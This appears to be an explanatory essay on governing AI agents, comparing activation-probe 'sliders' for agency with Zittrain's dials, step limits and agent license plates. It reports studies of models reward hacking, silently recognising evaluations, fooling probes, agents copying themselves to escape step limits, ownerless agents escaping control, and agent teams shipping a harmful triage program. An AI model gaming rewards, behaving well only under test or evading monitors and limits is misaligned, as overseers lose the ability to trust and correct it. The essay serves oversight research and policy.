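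The definitions also partly depend on intelligence. Goal persistence includes adapting a strategy when the first one fails, and a weak agent may stop after one refusal because it can't think of anything else to try. Independent operation requires *reasonable* assumptions, which a weak agent is less likely to make. A probe trained on such examples might detect competence, and turning the slider down might then make the agent less intelligent. Researchers could check by lowering persistence and giving the agent an ordinary reasoning test. They could also give every agent the same list of alternative restaurants, so that none had to think of its own, and count how many each one tried.

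Some evidence suggests that rigidity, at least, is separate from capability. *Right vs. Right* (2024) gave LLMs dilemmas between two values, then told them to prefer the value they hadn't chosen and counted how often they switched. The models' rigidity had no consistent relation to their size, a rough guide to capability, but it varied from one pair of values to another. A single rigidity score could therefore hide a preference that an agent won't give up.

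Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, object to the idea of measuring agency in an individual system. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, when they treat them as answerable for what they do, so the same chatbot may be an agent to one user and not to another. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They also suspect that talk of increasingly agentic models suits companies that want to blame the model when something goes wrong. They favor licensing, in which society permits a system to act in a limited domain and keeps someone accountable, as California has done with self-driving cars.

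Boddy and Joseph could drop the word "agency" and lose very little, because whether a system keeps looking for a restaurant after three refusals is a fact about its behavior, whatever people call it. The objection is stronger against independent operation. An agent's activations may be the same in an office where someone reviews every booking as in one where nobody does, even though only the first office supervises it closely. A probe might detect a tendency to go ahead without asking, but a regulator would still have to find out what the agent has permission to do and whether anyone is there to answer its questions.

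### Can a model fool a probe?

An agent could mislead its overseers by writing a reassuring account of what it was doing. Boddy and Joseph argue that probes are more robust against such deception because they read activations rather than output. Part of this argument has become stronger since 2025, because written output is becoming a poorer guide to a model's reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

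Probes have also caught things that people or software reading the output would miss. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models, used simple coding examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. Its probes detected cases that LLMs reading the models' written reasoning had missed, and they worked well beyond their training data. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. This broad count includes copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently.

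Another method describes a model's activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to write the descriptions and another to reconstruct the activations from them. They used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, and found that Claude sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. This is a problem for mandatory testing, because an agent that recognizes a test may behave well only until the test is over. Inspectors would also need to examine activations during ordinary use.

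It is much harder to establish how often such tools are wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, but do not have them. A model that gives a false answer may be lying, or it may be mistaken or playing a role. Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the problem and found them valuable but insufficient on their own. Lindsey, whose team works on tools of this kind, writes that improving and evaluating them has become more urgent as models' written reasoning reveals less.

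The slider also needs a better probe than a monitor does. A monitor only has to raise an alarm, which a person can then investigate. The slider's controller keeps adjusting the model until the probe gives the target reading. If an adjustment changes the reading without changing the behavior, the controller may stop there and report success. Training could cause the same problem. If developers reward a model for low readings, a model that the probe misreads gets the same reward as one that really is less persistent.

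Developers might do this without meaning to, and they would have a financial reason to overlook it if their insurance premiums depended on the score. Inspectors could guard against it by training their own probes, keeping them secret from the developer, and checking the readings against what the agent does when someone tells it to stop.

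## How does his position compare with Zittrain's and the center's wider discussion?

Boddy and Joseph would control an agent from inside its model. Zittrain is more concerned with what happens once the agent is out in the world and other people and agents have to deal with it. He made his case in a July 2024 essay for *The Atlantic*, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", and in a podcast that October, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), both before Joseph became the center's chief scientist. Kevin Frazier, who hosted the podcast, later wrote with Joseph about agents' memory.

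### Three dials

Zittrain thinks of agency as three dials, each running from 0 to 11. The first measures how far a system works out its own plan from a general goal. People can take responsibility for what a computer does when they give it exact orders, but if they only name a goal, they may get a result they never considered. The second measures how far the system acts outside the chat window. Zittrain was shocked by how quickly ChatGPT acquired plugins that let it order a pizza or place a trade.

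The third dial is what he calls "set-it-and-forget-it", which describes a system that keeps running without further human input. Its owner could pay for ten years of computing in advance, as people do with domain names, and walk away. In his nastiest example, a modern curse, someone spends $500 on an agent that poses as hundreds of strangers to make another person miserable wherever their name appears online. The attacks continue long after the buyer has forgotten the grudge.

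Zittrain's agent resembles the ones without a principal that Joseph described two years later. But Joseph attributes the loss of control he expects to competition and to the way developers train models, while in Zittrain's account the owner only has to stop keeping track of the agent. An agent can become ownerless without being misaligned, because it may still be doing exactly what someone once told it to do.

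### How a book came to cost $23 million

Zittrain also worries about harm that no single agent causes. His main example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. Two US market regulators later traced its start to a program selling futures contracts, which are bets on where the stock market will go. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast-trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster.

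Zittrain called the accounts of the crash equivocal. He used the crash mainly to illustrate a pattern in which people write or train each program without accounting for the others.

He illustrated the pattern with a used book on Amazon that cost about $2.4 million, while the only other copy cost nearly $2 million. One seller's program set its price 1% below the other seller's, and the other seller's program set its price about 30% above the first's. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 29% (0.99 × 1.30 = 1.287).

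Zittrain was speaking from memory. The biologist Michael Eisen, who followed the prices at the time, gave exact figures in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. The two expensive copies of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* were new, while used copies started at $35.54. One seller charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price, so prices grew by about 26.8% each round.

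The difference between Eisen's rate and Zittrain's hardly matters for Zittrain's argument. Eisen saw the cheaper seller change its price about once a day. At that pace, a price of $135 would take about 51 days to reach the peak of $23.7 million at Eisen's rate and about 48 days at Zittrain's. Somebody noticed the day after the peak, and the price of the cheaper copy fell to $106.23.

Each seller had a plausible reason for its rule. One wanted to have the cheapest new copy. Eisen guessed that the other didn't own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. With the first seller's discount at 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% would still have pushed prices up, though a smaller markup would have done so more slowly.

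### Loyalty, step limits and license plates

Zittrain's first remedy is to take the word "agent" in its legal sense, as someone who must put a client's lawful interests before their own. An AI agent shouldn't choose investments for the commission any more than a financial adviser should. He has worked on this idea with the law professor Jack Balkin, who coined the term "information fiduciaries" for online companies that would owe their users such a duty. Zittrain is particularly wary of agents that are free to use, because their providers have to make money some other way.

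Kolt (2026) objects in the *Notre Dame Law Review* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of keeping human agents honest, may not work on AI systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at enormous speed and scale. Joseph's project to detect a model's loyalty would help with the monitoring, if it succeeded.

Loyalty wouldn't have kept down the price of the book, though, because both programs were already serving their sellers. Zittrain seems aware of this limit. In a conversation with the AI researcher Aleksander Mądry, published by the Berkman Klein Center, he asked what agents owe "society at large" as well as the people they talk to.

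Zittrain's second remedy comes from internet engineering. Each packet of data carries a number called its "time to live". Every router that passes the packet on subtracts one, and the router that brings the number to zero discards the packet, so a misdirected packet can't circle forever. Zittrain would similarly make an agent stop after a certain number of steps until a person restarted it. Some agents could have more steps than others, but one with a million steps on its label would invite suspicion.

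A step limit is hard to set. The two booksellers needed only about 51 price changes each to reach $23.7 million, far fewer than the 256 hops that Zittrain mentioned for packets, while a coding agent may need thousands of steps for legitimate work. Agents can also copy themselves, which Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) raise as a problem for identifying them. Copying is just as much a problem for counting their steps. Agents could escape the limit if each copy started a new count, and even if each copy inherited the old count, an agent with 20 steps left that doubled at every step would become more than a million agents before they all stopped. The copies would have to divide the remaining steps among themselves, and somebody would have to check that they did. Routers count the hops for packets, but an agent may take most of its steps on its owner's computers.

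The third remedy is a label, like a license plate, attached to what an agent sends over the network. It would identify the sender as an agent and provide a way to reach whoever was behind it, without making that person's name public. Zittrain suggests encouraging people to use labels by capping the liability of those who do. Someone who received an order for a thousand pizzas from an unlabeled agent would have reason to question the order.

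A label is only useful if it is true, but Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* points out that any program can identify itself to a website as an ordinary Chrome browser, and the site cannot verify this. Amazon's main complaint against the AI company Perplexity is that its Comet browser identifies itself as Chrome when an agent is using it.

Hadfield and colleagues describe a possible solution from a workshop in August 2026. An agent would register with a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier. A business could check that the identifier existed and, for a riskier transaction, ask for more information about the agent or its principal. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start doing this without a new law. Someone would still be in charge of the registry, however. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a paper by Alan Chan and colleagues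 that Zittrain recommends, discusses how such measures could affect privacy and the concentration of power.

The liability cap can also shift losses to victims. If a labeled agent does $5 million of damage and the cap is $1 million, the victims bear the other $4 million. Boddy and Joseph's insurance proposal would instead require companies to carry enough cover to pay for harm.

### Dials and dimensions

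Boddy and Joseph don't compare their three dimensions with Zittrain's dials, so any match between them is an interpretation. Zittrain's first dial most closely matches their dimension of independent operation. An agent that receives a vague request and fills in the rest is high on both.

Goal persistence overlaps with the third dial, but an agent can be high on one and low on the other. An agent that tries a hotel after a restaurant turns it down is persistent even if its user is watching the whole time. The booksellers' programs ran for weeks with apparently nobody watching, but they never had to work around an obstacle.

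Boddy and Joseph's scheme has no counterpart to the second dial. A model with every slider at its maximum still can't order lunch without a browser or some other connection to the restaurant. This omission is significant because taking away an agent's payment card is much easier than adjusting its activations. The dials, in turn, leave out preference rigidity. An agent that always books the cheapest restaurant, even for a special occasion, may rank no higher on any dial than one that adapts to the request.

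The two schemes also suit different kinds of control. A slider needs a model with activations to read, so it wouldn't have worked on the pricing programs, which apparently just multiplied one number by another. Testing either program alone would have revealed nothing alarming. But Amazon could have held any listing priced at more than a hundred times the cheapest used copy, without knowing how the sellers set their prices.

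Rules outside the model can also help after something has gone wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) includes incident reporting and "rollbacks", which void or undo what an agent has done. A rollback could cancel a mistaken order, but it couldn't undo the disclosure of a secret. The weakness of outside controls is that an agent with bad intentions may look normal until it acts on them, and a probe might help with this.

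Zittrain is also less comfortable with hard limits on the technology. In the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025), he said he was "deeply skeptical" of regulating computing power, an approach that Boddy and Joseph compare to their ceilings on agency. He feared that if it worked, it would give governments too much power to monitor private technology, but he thought it probably wouldn't work. Developers may find ways to spread training over many scattered machines, and modifying an existing model takes far less computing power than building one. He allowed that such limits might work for special risks from the most powerful models.

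His worry about surveillance applies to agency ceilings too, since an inspector would have to look inside private models. His point about existing models is a weaker objection to ceilings, because an inspector could measure a model's agency after someone had modified it. Zittrain thought laboratory tests were reasonable, but that much more could go wrong "between the lab and the street". He wanted companies at least to keep an inventory of where they were using AI, which regulators could require with little intervention.

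### What the workshops asked

By 2026, Joseph and Zittrain were exploring both kinds of control together. The attention Claude Code was getting prompted them and Alex Pascal, the center's executive director, to organize a closed workshop on February 9, which staff including Boddy helped research and design. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026), participants discussed whether standards for identifying agents could come from industry, regulation or the sort of collaboration that produced the internet's protocols, and what oversight would keep agents' actions understandable to people. A question about technical measures covered both "controlling levels of operational agency", which is Boddy and Joseph's idea, and attaching identifiers to agents, which is closer to Zittrain's.

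Joseph and Zittrain organized a second workshop on March 9 and 10. The Berkman Klein Center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026) lists questions about how closely to tether agents to the people who create them, whether agents should have license plates, and how anonymous those plates should be. It also lists the question of how to respond to mass teams of agents that could coordinate well enough to influence markets and democratic institutions. The center reported that participants left with "concrete, actionable ideas", but its announcement doesn't describe any of them.

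### Are teams of agents less safe?

The concern about large teams now has some experimental support. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team using the same model, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

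The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them and sending everyone else home would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

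Teams using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But when the job was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the others, so a developer couldn't have predicted one result from the other.

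Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, the single agent had a 24-point advantage, which shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted statistically for those three behaviors. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

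Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was for the manager to write a safety document and put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any file. Zittrain had made a similar point about earlier computer failures, saying that people had perhaps learned the lesson but "nobody owned putting the lesson into practice."

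The result is a problem for anyone who wants to make agents safer by reducing their independence. A regulator might want a coding agent to stick to its assigned part and not interfere with the rest. In these teams, that restraint let dangerous programs through, and the agent in charge of safety needed more freedom than the others. Boddy and Joseph's sliders could be set higher for that agent, but a regulator who tested each agent separately might never find out that it needed more freedom.

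The experiment was very different from the swarms that concern Joseph. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, in teams of nine to twelve, and picked programming tasks on which earlier research had found a gap. The agents in each team shared a goal, and a manager can put one of its own agents in charge of safety. Rival booksellers' agents have no common manager who could do this.

### A new species or any other technology?

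Seven weeks before its interview with Joseph, *Harvard Magazine* published one with Pascal under a headline that included "Regulate AI Like Any Other Technology" (Farrar, 2026). Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, asked why people should treat AI differently from other products. He wanted policymakers to say what the technology is for, set the right incentives and accountability, and put less emphasis on rules for particular kinds of system.

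The two headlines make Pascal and Joseph sound further apart than they are. Joseph compares only self-governing agents to a new species, and Pascal said that he was "concerned about the emergence of truly autonomous AI agents" and hoped the Hugging Face break-in had been a wake-up call. Like Zittrain, Pascal warned that regulators who wait until they understand a technology may be too late to do anything about it.

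Joseph and Pascal differ in emphasis. Joseph looks for the next problem, while Pascal thinks catastrophic risk gets a disproportionate share of attention and wants more of that attention to go to AI in health care, employment and education. Pascal also said that policymakers don't need to understand AI at a deep technical level to regulate it. That may be true of a rule that makes a company pay for damage, but a legal limit on preference rigidity would require regulators, or somebody they trusted, to understand what a probe was measuring.

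Joseph, Zittrain and Weinstock focus on wider disagreements than these in their 2026 course, *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance: The AI Triad*. The triad consists of enthusiasts, worriers and skeptics. The Berkman Klein Center introduces the course by calling AI "a battleground of competing values, incentives, and worldviews". Joseph doesn't fit neatly into one camp, since he urges people to embrace coding agents but also expects some agents to escape human control.

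Other people's views are just as hard to classify, judging by a panel at the center in September 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Microsoft's Ken Archer, who put the chance of artificial general intelligence at zero but was "super excited" about AI. Jackson Kernion of Anthropic was more worried about misuse than about runaway capability. He called the summer's break-ins "clear failures of alignment" but said it was "not that hard" to monitor systems and know when they are hacking, and that nobody had been doing so in the well-known cases. If he is right, the companies could have caught those agents without a slider or a license plate, though such monitoring wouldn't cover an agent that has no owner.
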